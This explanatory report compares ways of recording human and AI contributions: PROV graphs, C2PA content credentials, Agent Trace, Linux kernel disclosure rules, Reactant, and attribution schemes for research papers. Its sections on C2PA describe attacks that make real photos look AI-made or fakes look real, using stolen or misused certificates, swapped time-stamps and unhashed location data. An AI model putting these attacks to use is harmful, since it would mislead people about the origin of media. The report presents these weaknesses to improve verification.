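One research project, F(AI)²R, tries to make the human contribution easier to see. According to *AIPOCH Open-Science* (2026), it records human and AI contributions and whether anyone has verified the claims. Krebs explains in *User contributions* that the project also keeps a separate log of what its human author contributed, because none of its existing records (grades for claims, a logbook of sessions and a graph of activities) made this clear to an outside reader on its own. The log describes the author's contribution but doesn't measure its size, and it relies on someone to describe the work fairly.

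Causal responsibility is even harder to determine from a record. Wang and colleagues point out that a log can show that an AI agent sent a message, but not that the outcome would have been different without it. They leave open whether their model needs a new relation for responsibility when AI agents delegate work to one another.

### Missing steps

A system like PROV-AGENT records only the steps that developers have connected to it. If Priya copies the report into a chatbot on her phone, asks for a clearer version and pastes the result back, the laboratory's record will show a new version from Priya, with no sign that she used a chatbot or that a step is missing.

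*AgentTrails* (2026) presents a way to reconstruct provenance from an AI agent's raw logs, so developers don't have to modify the running system. The method can also line up several runs of the same task for comparison. It is useful when logs exist but nobody has recorded how the steps depend on each other. It can't recover the chatbot's edit, which left no trace in the laboratory's logs.

Reconstructed links can also be wrong. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) tested whether software could check where the numbers in papers written by AI research agents came from. The simplest check looked for a matching value. It accepted 87% of the claims whose number had come from the wrong source or had no source that anyone could find, because a number like 40 may appear in many places for unrelated reasons. A stricter check was right about 95% of the claims it approved, but it approved only 34% of the claims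 that were traceable. These percentages are rough because the final test sample had only 60 claims.

Researchers don't yet have an agreed way to measure how complete a record is. Wang and colleagues explain that this is difficult because a missing step is by definition unrecorded. They suggest testing a recording system on a controlled run that a separate program has fully logged. Such a test would show how many steps the system misses under those conditions, but not what happened on Priya's phone.

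### Who keeps the record?

The laboratory that produced a forecast usually keeps the record of how it was made. If the forecast is badly wrong, the laboratory may have reasons to hide a step or change who appears to have approved it. Wang and colleagues found no reports that any of the systems they compared signed its records or protected them against later changes. Whoever operates the AI agent could edit, rearrange or delete parts of the log. This matters little when developers are debugging their own system, but it makes the log poor evidence for an outside auditor.

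PROV can record who wrote a provenance record. A *bundle* is a set of provenance statements that counts as an entity, so it can have its own provenance. W3C demonstrates this with two accounts of the same document, one attributed to a person who worked on it and the other to W3C as an organisation. An auditor could compare the laboratory's account of the forecast with one from the company that runs the AI model. But someone could falsify a bundle's attribution, because it is only another statement.

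Publishing a digital fingerprint of each file helps readers detect later changes. The archive for *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* includes a list of SHA-256 codes, short codes calculated from each file's contents, so a file that has been changed will no longer match its listed code. The codes can't reveal a step that someone left out before publication.

Laboratories may also have good reasons to withhold parts of a record, such as patient data or a confidential prompt. Wang and colleagues suggest protecting the order of the steps and the links between them without publishing what each step contained. An auditor could then detect a deleted or rearranged step, but couldn't check whether the forecast supported the report, because that requires reading both.

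## How do content credentials record a chain of human and AI edits?

Whoever runs a laboratory's workflow can edit its log, and files that leave the laboratory usually don't include the log. *Content credentials* address both problems. They are signed records of how a media file was made and later changed, and they can be stored inside the file. The standard for them comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic founded in 2021. Version 2.4 came out in April 2026. That July, C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identity synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026) explained how to apply the standard to work that AI has generated or edited.

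### From a statement to a signed manifest

C2PA's *Content Credentials* (2026), version 2.3 of the technical specification, sets out the parts of the record. A camera or an editing program puts them together in four steps:

1. It writes *assertions*, which are statements about the file, such as "an AI tool edited this area".
2. It calculates a hash of the file, a short code that changes if the file changes, and stores the hash as another assertion. This is the *hard binding*, which ties the record to one exact file.
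3. It lists the assertions in a *claim*, with a hash of each.
4. It signs the claim with a private key. A certificate identifies the key's holder, and anyone checking the file can see whether the certificate comes from an issuer on a trusted list.

The assertions, claim and signature together form a *manifest*, which covers one stage of the file's history. A program that later edits the file adds a new manifest, and the latest one is called the active manifest. Since certificates expire, the signature can include a time-stamp from a trusted clock to show that the certificate was valid when the claim was signed.

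A *validator*, the program that checks all this, notices some changes and not others:

| What someone does | What the validator finds |
|---|---|
| Changes a pixel | the file doesn't match its hash |
| Changes an assertion | the assertion doesn't match its hash in the claim |
| Changes the claim | the signature fails |
| Changes data that the file's hash leaves out | no mismatch |
| Deletes every manifest | no record to check |

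The file's hash has to leave out the manifest, because the manifest can't contain a hash of itself. A program may also leave other data out of the hash, such as where a photograph was taken, so the owner can remove it later.

Manifests form a history by listing *ingredients*, the earlier files or inputs used to make the new file. An ingredient has one of three relations to the new file. A parentOf ingredient is a file that someone opened and changed. A componentOf ingredient is something placed inside a larger work, like a photograph on a page. An inputTo ingredient is something fed into a computing process, such as a prompt given to an AI model. In PROV terms, parentOf and componentOf record what a file was derived from, while inputTo records only what a process used.

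If an ingredient has its own manifest, the new manifest stores a hash of that manifest, so nobody can alter the older record without breaking the link. The validator follows these links back and checks the signatures along the way. It usually has only the latest picture, so it can't check the older ones against their hashes. Instead, it relies on the program that opened each file, which should have checked the file then and recorded the result. An editing program that records a false result could therefore attach a genuine camera manifest to a picture the camera never took.

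### One photograph, four manifests

Suppose Omar, a photographer at Ana's newspaper, photographs a flooded street. Dana, the picture editor, tells an AI tool to remove a tree from the background and saves the file. She then brightens the colours herself, saves again, and places the picture on a blank page. Omar's camera and all of Dana's software support the standard, and each save adds a manifest.

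Every manifest of this kind lists *actions*, such as opening or cropping. An action can have a *digital source type*, a code for the kind of process that produced the content. The codes come from IPTC, the standards body whose metadata also helped to trigger Meta's "Made with AI" label. C2PA's July guide explains four that matter for mixed content:

| Digital source type | Meaning |
|---|---|
| trainedAlgorithmicMedia | a model created the whole work, without existing media as a main input |
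| compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia | a generative model added to, corrected or enhanced the work |
| compositeSynthetic | the work combines several elements, at least one of them from generative AI |
| humanEdits | a person produced the content |

The photograph's history would then look like this:

| Stage | Actions | Digital source type | Ingredients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omar takes the photograph | c2pa.created | a code for camera capture | none |
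| The AI tool removes the tree | c2pa.opened, c2pa.edited | compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia | parentOf: the camera's file; inputTo: Dana's prompt |
| Dana brightens the colours | c2pa.opened, c2pa.adjustedColor | humanEdits | parentOf: the picture without the tree |
| Dana places the picture on the page | c2pa.created, c2pa.placed | "empty" for the blank page, then compositeSynthetic | componentOf: the brightened picture |

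A reader who traces the ingredients back from the finished page can learn that a camera took the photograph, AI changed part of it, and a person adjusted the colours, which a yes-or-no label couldn't record. The code for the page is debatable. It fits if a photograph with one AI-filled patch counts as an AI element, but C2PA's short definition leaves that unclear. No stage here gets the code trainedAlgorithmicMedia, which would suit a wholly generated illustration if Dana added one to the page.

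Choosing which action to record can also involve judging whether an edit changes the content's meaning. Version 2.2 of C2PA's *Content Credentials* lists more than 20 actions, including c2pa.edited for changes that may alter the meaning and c2pa.enhanced for changes, such as noise reduction, that don't. Removing a tree from the skyline might be harmless, but if the flood had brought the tree down on someone's roof, removing it would change the story. Dana's software can't determine which is the case. The list also includes c2pa.unknown, for when something happened but the software can't specify what.

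### Where AI was used, which model, and what someone asked for

An action can include a *region of interest*, which marks the part of the work it affected. In the July guide's example, a tree was removed from a picture. The record marks a rectangle 415 pixels wide and 390 high, gives its position, and includes a note that the original content was a tree. An editor can then tell which part of the picture changed and what used to be there.

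Regions work for other media too. They can mark the seconds of a video in which AI replaced a speaker's face, or paragraphs 3 to 5 of a section in a PDF. C2PA prefers percentages to pixels for pictures that someone may later resize. Some editing tools don't work in clearly defined areas, and a manifest can be valid without a region. Without one, a reader can't tell whether AI changed the whole picture or the tool didn't record where it worked.

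Version 2.4 also has an *AI disclosure* assertion, which software can attach to an action or an ingredient. The assertion must give the type of model, and it may add the model's name, an identifier, the scientific field of the content, and a "human oversight level". Code that Google (2026) wrote to match version 2.4 lists three levels: fully autonomous, prompt-guided and human-validated.

This is the closest the standard comes to recording human review, but the three levels mix what a person did before the model ran ("prompt-guided") with what a person did afterwards ("human-validated"). Dana wrote a prompt and looked at the result, so either level would be accurate, but the field holds only one. "Human-validated" also doesn't show who checked the picture, what they compared it with, or whether they could have rejected it. Because the field is optional, a missing level doesn't mean that nobody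 checked.

The manifest can record the prompt as an inputTo ingredient, with the text embedded. Software can record reference images in the same way, along with the model's random seed and other settings. For Dana's edit, the prompt could help separate her responsibility from the tool's. If she asked the tool to remove a tree and it also removed a person standing under it, the prompt would show that she hadn't asked for that. Prompts can contain private information, so C2PA advises developers to get consent from whoever wrote a prompt before embedding it. A newspaper might well decide to leave prompts out.

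### Why reading one field isn't enough

C2PA's July guide isn't consistent about source types. Its example of removing a tree uses the code compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia. But another example, where AI enhances an existing file, uses trainedAlgorithmicMedia, which the guide defines as content "created entirely by a trained AI/ML model". That definition refers to the whole file, which counts against reading the code as a description of only the AI's contribution.

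Suppose Dana had used AI to reduce the noise in Omar's photograph, and her software's developers had copied that example. A platform that looked only for trainedAlgorithmicMedia would then label a real photograph as fully AI-generated, much as Meta did with its "Made with AI" label in 2024. The specification takes precedence over the guide, which is advice, but developers often copy examples.

A platform could also make the opposite mistake. After Dana brightens the colours, the active manifest contains humanEdits and nothing about AI. Software that read only that manifest would miss that AI removed the tree, which is recorded one stage earlier. C2PA's *A New Implementation Guide for Content Credentials* (2026) lists as a strength that one file can distinguish a human original from a later AI edit, but software can make that distinction only if it follows the ingredients back to the first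 c2pa.created action and reads each source type together with its action.

Even then, the history may have gaps. Under version 2.2, software can declare that its list of actions is complete. Without that declaration, readers may assume there were other edits. The order of actions within one manifest generally isn't significant either, so if Dana had removed the tree and brightened the colours before saving once, the manifest could list both edits without showing which came first. The recorded history also stops at any ingredient with no manifest of its own, such as a photograph from an older camera. The program that imports it can add a source type, but readers have only that program's statement to rely on.

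### Who signed, and who did the work?

A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key signed the statements and that nobody has changed them since, but not that the statements are true. Under C2PA's guiding principles, the standard shouldn't judge whether provenance data is good or bad, only whether it belongs to the file, has the right form and is free from tampering. If Omar photographed a screen showing an AI-generated flood, his camera would correctly record that it had captured a picture. A claim can also include assertions that the software gathered from elsewhere, which C2PA doesn't attribute to the signer.

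The signer is often not the person who did the work, since the signing key may belong to a camera or an app. In C2PA, the *claim generator* is the hardware or software that creates and signs the claim on the signer's behalf. In the example, the manifests record the name and version of Dana's editing software, but humanEdits shows only that some person changed the colours. This is almost the reverse of RO-Crate, whose "agent" field is only for people and organisations.

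C2PA chose this division. According to Quinn's slides for IPTC (2025), the standard changed how it treats personal and organisational identity with version 2.0 in January 2024. Slides from C2PA (2024) list identity as an extension to the standard, under a separate body, the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG).

The Creator Assertions Working Group's *Identity Assertion* lets a named person or organisation document their relationship to a work produced by them or for them. They make this statement independently of the claim generator, and readers can verify it separately. Omar could therefore put his name to the photograph and the newspaper could put its name to the page, whichever company's software they used, so a reader who spotted the missing tree would know whom to ask.

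An identity assertion is optional, like the oversight level, and it measures contributions no better than a PROV record does. Requiring names could also endanger photographers who have good reasons to stay anonymous.

### When the credential gets lost

The record is useful only if it reaches the reader. A screenshot is a new file, so it doesn't carry the manifest of the picture on the screen. A platform that compresses or shrinks an upload changes the file's bytes, so the picture no longer matches the old hash even if the manifest survives. Missing labels, like those in Indicator's test of five platforms, don't measure how often credentials are lost or broken in these ways, because a platform may have received a credential and ignored it.

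Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) examined these problems for Microsoft in *Media Integrity and Authentication*. Microsoft helped found C2PA, so it has little reason to exaggerate the standard's weaknesses. The team expects that until C2PA is more common, most files will have no recoverable provenance, either because someone removed it or because nobody added it.

As a recommended backup, the program that creates a picture adds an invisible watermark to it and stores a copy of the manifest in a database. If the manifest later disappears from the file, a validator can read an identifier in the watermark, look up the stored manifest, and compare its hash with the picture.

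To test how far such combinations can go, the team considered pictures with a manifest, a watermark and a *fingerprint*, a code calculated from a picture's general appearance so that near-copies still match. They listed 60 sets of results that a validator might get after various edits, errors and attacks. Only 20 gave high confidence, and in each of these either the manifest in the file was valid and matched the picture, or the watermark led to a stored manifest that matched it.

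The watermark in a compressed copy may lead to the right manifest, but the hash won't match, and the mismatch alone doesn't show whether a platform shrank the picture or someone swapped a face. So a watermark can recover the history of Omar's photograph after an upload, but it can't prove that the uploaded copy is faithful. Young and colleagues would keep such weaker results for specialist investigators, because the public might trust them too much.

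Platforms could fix much of this. Young and colleagues suggest that platforms let users download the full manifest and consider adding a manifest when they alter an upload. The standard already has an action for such changes, c2pa.transcoded. A platform that added a manifest would be vouching for the new copy, and readers would have to trust the platform.

Some credentials fail validation even though the file hasn't changed. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) describe a picture from a trial by Arizona's secretary of state that passed in January 2025 and failed a year later. They attribute such failures partly to expired certificates, and note that American law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months.

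### Making real photographs look fake, and fakes look real

Young and colleagues describe an attack that requires no forgery. An attacker takes a genuine photograph, for instance of police beating a protester, and uses an AI tool to make a trivial change in one corner. The tool accurately records that AI edited the picture. A crude validator then displays "AI-generated or modified", and the attacker can dismiss the whole event as fake.

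If the validator displays the original picture and marks the edited corner, viewers can see that the change doesn't matter. Leaving out the region of interest, which records where the edit was made, makes this attack easier.

The opposite attack makes an AI image look like a photograph. In Young and colleagues' version, the attacker removes the manifest and watermark, takes a screen capture, and signs it with a stolen certificate, adding an assertion that a camera took it. A good validator should catch this if somebody has reported the theft and the list of trusted signers is up to date.

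One case suggests that validators may not report that a certificate has been revoked. Golaszewski and colleagues report that Adam Horshack got a Nikon Z6 III camera to sign an AI image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, Adobe's inspection tool still reported the signature as valid, while another validator, Verifieddit, reported it as invalid. Neither reported the revocation. C2PA had approved both tools as conforming to its standard, but the standard makes checking for revoked certificates optional, partly to protect privacy.

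The team also found that nothing in the signed data refers to the time-stamp, so an attacker can replace it unnoticed. The Google Pixel 10 Pro leaves location data out of the hash, so the team was able to change the location in one of its photographs, and a conforming validator displayed the false location. Version 2.3 requires validators to report that a hash leaves out additional data, but that general notice wouldn't tell a viewer if Omar's picture showed a real flood but gave the wrong town.

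Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that nobody should yet rely on the standard for journalism or legal evidence. Young and colleagues are more hopeful, but mainly about files that a company generates and signs in its own well-protected data centre. They think an ordinary offline camera cannot provide high confidence, because its owner can tamper with it, and they want cameras to contain secure hardware. The evidence is therefore strongest for AI images from companies that choose to disclose them, and weaker for camera photographs, where a newspaper would most want proof.

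Golaszewski and colleagues say that the Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 adopt some of their suggestions, but that version 2.4 addresses none of their remaining concerns. Several of the repairs look feasible. A standard could require revocation checks and bind the time-stamp to the signed data, though repairs of this kind would not help when someone photographs a screen.

### Why Google signs every Pixel 10 photograph

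Most labelling schemes mark only AI content. The camera app on Google's Pixel 10 instead attaches a credential to every JPEG photograph it takes, whether or not the user asks for one (Lynch and Hanna, 2025, *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*).

Google wants to replace "AI" and "not AI" with a distinction between media that come with verifiable proof of how they were made and media that don't. Its main reason is the implied truth effect: when only AI pictures are labeled, people may assume that unlabeled ones are authentic. Both edited and untouched photographs can belong to the first group, because the credential records any edits.

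If a JPEG already has a content credential, Google Photos adds to it after any edit, with or without AI. If the picture has none, the app attaches one only when the user edits it with AI tools, so an old photograph cropped by hand stays without a credential. For pictures with no earlier credential, the one Google Photos attaches works much like an AI label.

The phone also addresses some of the security problems. It keeps its signing keys in a separate security chip, and Google issues certificates only after verifying that the device and the app are genuine. A protected clock lets the phone time-stamp a photograph without an internet connection. The camera app reached the highest security level that C2PA currently defines. None of this protected the location data in Golaszewski and colleagues' test, because the hash didn't include it.

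Google designed the system so that credentials don't identify the photographer. Each key signs only one picture, so nobody can link two photographs by comparing their keys, and Google says it keeps no logs that could connect a certificate to a user. This protects someone who posts holiday pictures under their own name and protest pictures anonymously. A Pixel credential can therefore show that a genuine phone took a picture, but not who was holding it. If Omar used a Pixel and wanted credit for his photograph, he would have to add his name by other means.

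Signing every photograph could also create a new version of the implied truth effect. Young and colleagues warn that, as credentials become common, people may grow suspicious of pictures that lack them. Those will include genuine footage of human rights abuses, filmed by witnesses whose phones couldn't sign it.

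## How are contributions recorded inside code, documents and research papers?

Programmers kept records of who changed what long before content credentials existed. Most software projects use a version control system such as Git, which saves each set of changes as a *revision* with the name of the person who made it. Git's "blame" command shows which revision last changed each line of a file. But if an AI tool writes a line and a programmer saves it, blame shows only the programmer's name.

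### Tracing a line of code to a conversation

Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) is a draft format for recording AI's part as well. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, published version 0.1.0 in January 2026 and asked for comments. A *trace record* lists the files that a tool worked on and, for each file, ranges of lines. It can link each range to the conversation that produced it, name the model, and give one of four types of contributor:

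| Type | Meaning |
|---|---|
| human | a developer wrote the code directly |
| ai | AI generated the code |
| mixed | a person edited AI's code, or AI edited a person's |
| unknown | nobody can determine where the code came from |

Suppose Mei, a programmer at Ana's newspaper, asks an AI agent for code that sends readers a flood alert when the river passes 4 metres. The agent writes lines 10 to 25 of a file, and Mei saves them as revision A. The next day, in revision B, she changes the 4 in line 18 to 4.5 and adds five lines at the top of the file, which pushes everything else down. A colleague who wants to know who wrote what is now line 24 would take three steps:

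1. Use blame to find the revision that last changed the line. This is revision A, where it was line 19.
2. Open the trace record for revision A and that file.
3. Find the range that includes line 19. It runs from line 10 to line 25, has the type "ai", and links to Mei's conversation.

The colleague has to look for line 19, not line 24, because the line numbers in a trace record refer to the file as it was at that revision. The conversation may be more useful than the type, because it would show that Mei asked for an alert at 4 metres and so chose the original figure, even though AI typed it.

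The same steps trace the alert level, now on line 23, to revision B. Mei edited a line that AI had written, so the correct type is "mixed". The format has no field for how much of a mixed range each side wrote, or which part. Mei wrote only one number on the line and AI wrote the rest, but that number determines when people get a warning. Her colleague would have to compare the two revisions to learn that she wrote it.

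Deleted lines are another gap. Cursor counts a deletion as a contribution, but every range needs a first and last line in the saved file, which no longer contains the deleted line. If the AI agent had removed a check for broken river sensors, no range could cover it.

Programmers also rewrite a project's history, for example with a *rebase*, which reapplies a series of changes on top of a newer version of the project. Git gives each rewritten revision a new identifier, so if the trace record still has the old one, the colleague's search fails at step 2. Jujutsu, another version-control system, avoids this because its change identifiers stay the same through a rebase. Merging several revisions into one causes a similar problem. Cursor leaves both problems to the developers who implement the format and says that their solutions may influence later versions.

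A trace record can include a hash of each range of code, so a tool can recognise the code after someone moves it. The hash stops matching once anyone edits the range. A trace record is easier to falsify than a content credential, because its format has no field for a signature and Cursor's examples use a fast hash that isn't designed to resist forgery.

Few tools are known to have adopted the format. In April 2026, the software consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) reported "early signals of adoption", citing support in the coding tools Cline and OpenCode and an implementation called Git AI. The specification is still at version 0.1.0. Wider use would help researchers such as Khosravani and Mockus, who could tell which projects had used Cursor but not which changes it had made.

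### Why Linux dropped its AI tag

The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, tried a much simpler way to record contributions. They asked contributors to disclose help from AI and required a person to certify the code, but only the certification requirement has lasted.

The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* documentation states that "AI agents MUST NOT add Signed-off-by tags." Contributors use this tag to certify the Developer Certificate of Origin, a statement that they have the right to submit the code, and the documentation says only humans can legally do so. The person submitting the code must review everything AI generated, make sure it complies with the kernel's licence, add their own tag, and take full responsibility for the contribution, though what the signature means for legal liability is a separate question.

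The document also covers AI assistants that find and fix bugs. An assistant must state explicitly if it couldn't build or test a fix, and it must never send anything to the maintainers itself.

The disclosure rule changed twice in 2026. At first, contributors were supposed to add an "Assisted-by" tag naming the AI tool and model version. In July, Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants* proposed shortening this to "Assisted-by: LLM", because naming models gave software companies free advertising and added little useful information. One developer suggested listing what the model had done, such as design, code or tests. Corbet also mentioned that at least one maintainer was deleting the tags before accepting patches (proposed changes to the kernel).

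Others wanted to remove the tag. Jeff Layton (2026), in *Documentation: remove the requirement for LLM attribution*, argued that the data was incomplete and that nobody had explained what it was for. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, replied that he wanted to know when a patch involved a language model so he could review it accordingly.

By October, Kroah-Hartman supported removing the tag. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports the figures behind the new proposal. About 10% of 18,533 changes to the upcoming version of Linux carried the tag, although developers believed AI use was much more common. Many contributors didn't know about the rule, and others ignored it on purpose. Posch's *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (2026) reports that the maintainers had decided to drop the requirement.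 The current document no longer contains it.

The sign-off is easier to enforce than the "Assisted-by" tag because a patch without a sign-off is visibly incomplete, while an AI-assisted patch without the tag looks like one that a person wrote alone.

LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post, argues that without the tag, nobody will be able to tell easily whether AI-generated code introduced a serious defect. The post quotes a report that maintainers still want to know how a patch was made, but would rather read it in the cover letter, the message that introduces a set of patches. A cover letter would give Kroah-Hartman the signal he wanted for his reviews, but someone tracing a fault five years later would probably have to search old emails for it.

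### Which request changed which words?

Mei's colleague could trace a line of code to a conversation, but a paragraph of prose may be the result of a dozen requests, each affecting a few words. Xiao (2026), in *Who Asked for This?*, presents a system called Reactant that records each request separately. An author types a short instruction into the document beside the passage it concerns, such as "edit: shorten". An AI agent then deals with the instructions one at a time:

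1. Reactant saves the current text and the exact instruction.
2. The AI agent edits a copy and submits a list of its changes, marking each one as an addition, a deletion or a transformation.
3. Reactant checks that these changes, together with the unchanged text, produce exactly the new version. If they do, it stores the list with the instruction.

In one of Xiao's examples, the AI agent proofreads the sentence "We recieved report from the the editor yesterday." The record contains three changes:

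| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| transformation | recieved | received |
| addition | nothing | the (before "report") |
| deletion | the (repeated before "editor") | nothing |

The transformation links a reworded passage to the wording it replaced. Buneman, Chapman and Cheney's editing log for biologists had no such link.

Reactant's check can't use the saved versions to distinguish an AI agent that corrects a word from one that deletes the word and independently writes a replacement, because both can produce identical text. The link therefore depends on the AI agent's own declaration. The check also doesn't show that the AI agent understood the instruction or that the new text is true.

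Xiao used Reactant to write the paper and traces part of its introduction as an example. Clicking "faster" in the phrase "faster editing" brings up the request that introduced the word. The whole passage's history includes four main requests. The first was for a paragraph on three advantages of the system, the second for a supporting citation, and the third for a different paper by the same researchers. The fourth was for the AI agent to present the claim as being in line with earlier findings. An "AI-edited" label would be accurate for this passage, but it wouldn't show that the claim came before its supporting citation.

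The history also has gaps. Of the introduction's 62 recorded versions, 38 came from requests, one was the starting text, and 23 contained changes made outside Reactant. The author may have typed those changes or pasted them from a chatbot. Reactant labels them as changes that no recorded request explains, so readers can see where the gaps are.

Xiao evaluated Reactant through informal discussions with only three colleagues, all experienced researchers, who used it for more than four months. Each reported at least 100 recorded requests across three or more projects. One was puzzled by a passage in a paper written with a student, and traced it to an instruction so vague that the AI agent had also changed another file. Xiao made no formal comparison with other tools, so the study can't show whether Reactant is easier or faster to use than an ordinary chatbot.

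The same paper gives a reason not to rely on memory instead, citing a study by Zindulka and colleagues in which people misremembered, a week later, whether they or an AI had produced ideas and text. Accuracy fell most for material that people and AI had worked on together. Authors often write a contribution statement long after the first draft, so even an honest one may be wrong about whose idea something was.

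### What should a research paper disclose?

Many journals already publish statements of who did what, often using CRediT, a standard list of contributor roles such as conceptualisation, methodology, writing the original draft, and reviewing and editing. Xexéo (2026) points out in *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* that CRediT was designed for people and describes roles in a work, not changes to particular passages. Like a role in a PROV record, a credit for "writing" doesn't show how much of the text someone wrote.

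Xexéo proposes rating a text on six separate scales, or facets. The ratings can apply to a whole document or to a single paragraph. Xexéo also rated the paper itself:

| Facet | Lowest level | Highest level | Xexéo's own paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form: how far did revision change the text? | no change | restructured throughout | 4 out of 4 |
| Generation: how did the text come about? | a person wrote it | a multi-step AI process produced it | 4 out of 5, a long exchange with AI |
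| Evaluation: who checked it? | nobody | several reviewers or independent checks | 3 out of 4, full human review |
| Intent: why use AI? | no stated purpose | help with ideas and argument | 4 out of 4 |
| Control: who directed the work? | a person | a largely autonomous process | 2 out of 4, a person guiding AI |
| Traceability: can anyone reconstruct the process? | no record | independently verifiable record | 2 out of 4, prompts or excerpts |

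Unlike the five-level scale for AI writing, these ratings show whether anyone checked the text. The intent facet also covers cases where AI suggests the argument and a person writes every sentence, which word counts don't capture.

Six ratings for every paragraph would be a lot of work, so Xexéo treats the first three facets as the minimum and warns that a longer list could cause fatigue and false precision. For instance, it may be hard to decide whether an edit improved a passage's style or restructured its argument. The proposal includes one worked example, which can't show whether two authors would choose the same levels for the same text.

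Tian and Narayanan (2026), in *From Formulation to Articulation*, suggest describing a paper's substantive components separately instead of dividing it by paragraph. These components could include a counterexample, a calculation or a *lemma* (an intermediate result that helps to prove a theorem). Tian and Narayanan work in information theory, the mathematics of storing and sending data, where AI now contributes to many proofs. For each stage of the research, authors would explain who formulated the problem, how AI helped to solve it, who checked the result, and who wrote the explanation.

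In this scheme, the length of a contribution doesn't determine its importance. If AI supplies a two-line lemma that overcomes the main obstacle in a 40-page proof, the authors should disclose it prominently. Tian and Narayanan reject percentage splits because the percentages can differ depending on whether they are based on time spent, amount of text, number of proof steps or originality. The contributions may also depend on one another, as when a person simplifies the problem enough for AI to find the lemma, which the person then needs to complete the proof.

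The scheme also separates the origin of a component from its verification. If AI writes a lemma and the authors check it, the lemma is still AI-assisted, but the theorem that relies on it can count as checked. A theorem that people proved themselves doesn't count as fully checked if it relies on an AI-written lemma that nobody has verified.

One of their case studies shows why a single description of a paper can mislead. Mahdavifar and Beirami proved the Courtade–Kumar conjecture, which concerns how much a single bit can reveal about a noisy message, and extended their work to several bits. AI systems produced the single-bit proof under the authors' general direction. For the extension, the authors chose the constructions and the computational questions, and interpreted the evidence. "Proved by AI" would be a fair description of only the single-bit proof.

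When people and AI exchange ideas for weeks, nobody may be able to tell who came up with which lemma. In that case, Tian and Narayanan would accept an account of the whole paper that identifies any decisive contributions the authors can still distinguish.

### How often do people disclose?

Most of these records are self-reported. Agent Trace and Reactant capture some steps automatically, but only in the tools that support them. CRediT statements, Xexéo's ratings and accounts of individual lemmas depend on what authors remember and choose to report.

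The kernel figures give only a rough idea of how often people disclose AI use, because nobody knows how many of the 18,533 changes involved AI. If AI helped with 30% of them, about one in three of those carried the tag, compared with one in six if it helped with 60%. Disclosure was rarer still in the flagged newspaper articles that Russell and colleagues checked by hand. Neither rate necessarily holds for research papers, whose authors face different rules and penalties.

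Papers that disclose AI use often leave out the details. Tian and Narayanan classify eight of their case studies as having limited information about how the work was done. In several of these, readers can't tell whether AI found the result after one prompt or a long exchange. In a paper on zero-error capacity, the authors accept responsibility but don't state that anyone checked the whole argument. By contrast, a researcher named Tan includes a sentence in each of two papers stating that he independently verified every mathematical statement and proof in the final version. Tian and Narayanan call this "unusually explicit".

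## What does each kind of record keep and lose on the same article?

Suppose Ana's newspaper had kept four records of the flood article: database lineage, a PROV graph, content credentials and a line-level trace. Assume it saved the text after every step and all its software worked as designed. The trace uses Cursor's format for code, with one sentence of the article on each line. A week after publication, a resident complains about the summary, and Ben tries to find out what happened.

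| Question | Database lineage | PROV graph | Content credentials | Line-level trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which inputs does the claim about 40 homes depend on? | recording, transcript, notes and both versions of the text | the same files, if the software logged them | any earlier files listed as ingredients | not recorded |
| Which step dropped "up to"? | a difference between two linked versions, with no step named | Model B's edit, if Ben compares the versions before and after | an edit, without the old wording | the revision with Model B's edit, if Ben compares it with the one before |
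| Was that agent human or AI? | not recorded | software, named as Model B | AI, from the digital source type | "ai" or "mixed" |
| On whose behalf did it act? | not recorded | whoever ran Model B, and through them the newspaper | not recorded | perhaps clear from the linked conversation |
| Which words did it change? | not recorded | only if each passage is a separate entity | a marked region, if the software added one | the changed lines, and the exact words after a comparison |
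| Who approved, and when? | not recorded | Ben, with the time, if the software logged it | the time of signing; Ben only if he added an identity assertion | who saved each revision and when, but not who approved it |
| What survives if the text is pasted into an email? | nothing | nothing | usually nothing, sometimes a hidden manifest | nothing, though unchanged passages may match a stored hash |
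| Who could falsify the entry? | anyone who controls the database | anyone who controls the log | mainly the signer, before signing | anyone who can edit the trace files |

Lineage is normally the most exact record of dependence. If the newspaper had got its figure by counting addresses in a council table, lineage would list the 40 rows behind it. The flood article is harder because four models handled the text between the recording and the summary, so the newspaper can only answer cautiously that the claim depends on everything those models received, including all of Ana's notes. Lineage also records little about agents. The newspaper could add a column for who made each version, but Ben's approval still wouldn't appear.

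Ben could answer more of his questions from the PROV graph than from any other record, but most of the answers depend on what the newspaper chose to log. W3C's *PROV-O*, which expresses PROV in a web data format, lets users adopt only the parts they need for the level of detail they want. The newspaper could therefore record one activity, "producing the article", and associate Ana, Ben and all four models with it. That record would be valid PROV, but it wouldn't show who dropped "up to".

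To rely on the lineage, the graph or the trace, the resident has to trust everyone who has had access to the files since publication, including Ben. A content credential mainly requires the resident to trust the signer, but its signature would still be valid if the newspaper's software had wrongly recorded Model B's rewording as a human edit.

The line-level trace is the quickest way to find the missing words, but it doesn't show where the figure came from. If Model A typed the sentence and Model B shortened it, the trace labels the line "ai", even though the official supplied the figure. Lineage traces the figure back to the interview but doesn't show who typed the sentence.

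### What happens in the email?

Three of the records stay on the newspaper's computers when someone copies the article. A content credential may travel with the text, depending on how the newspaper attached it. Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* supports the three methods in version 2.4 of the C2PA standard. A web page can hold or link to the manifest in its header, which readers don't copy when they select the article. A structured file, such as source code, can hold it in a comment. For plain text, software can encode the manifest as invisible characters at the end.

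Encypher, which sells related services, says that the invisible characters persist through copying and pasting. An independent experiment with a different set of invisible characters partly supports this. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) reports that hidden information in online posts and articles was fully recoverable after copying, but that in a PDF only 20 of 130 characters survived in one font and 2 in another.

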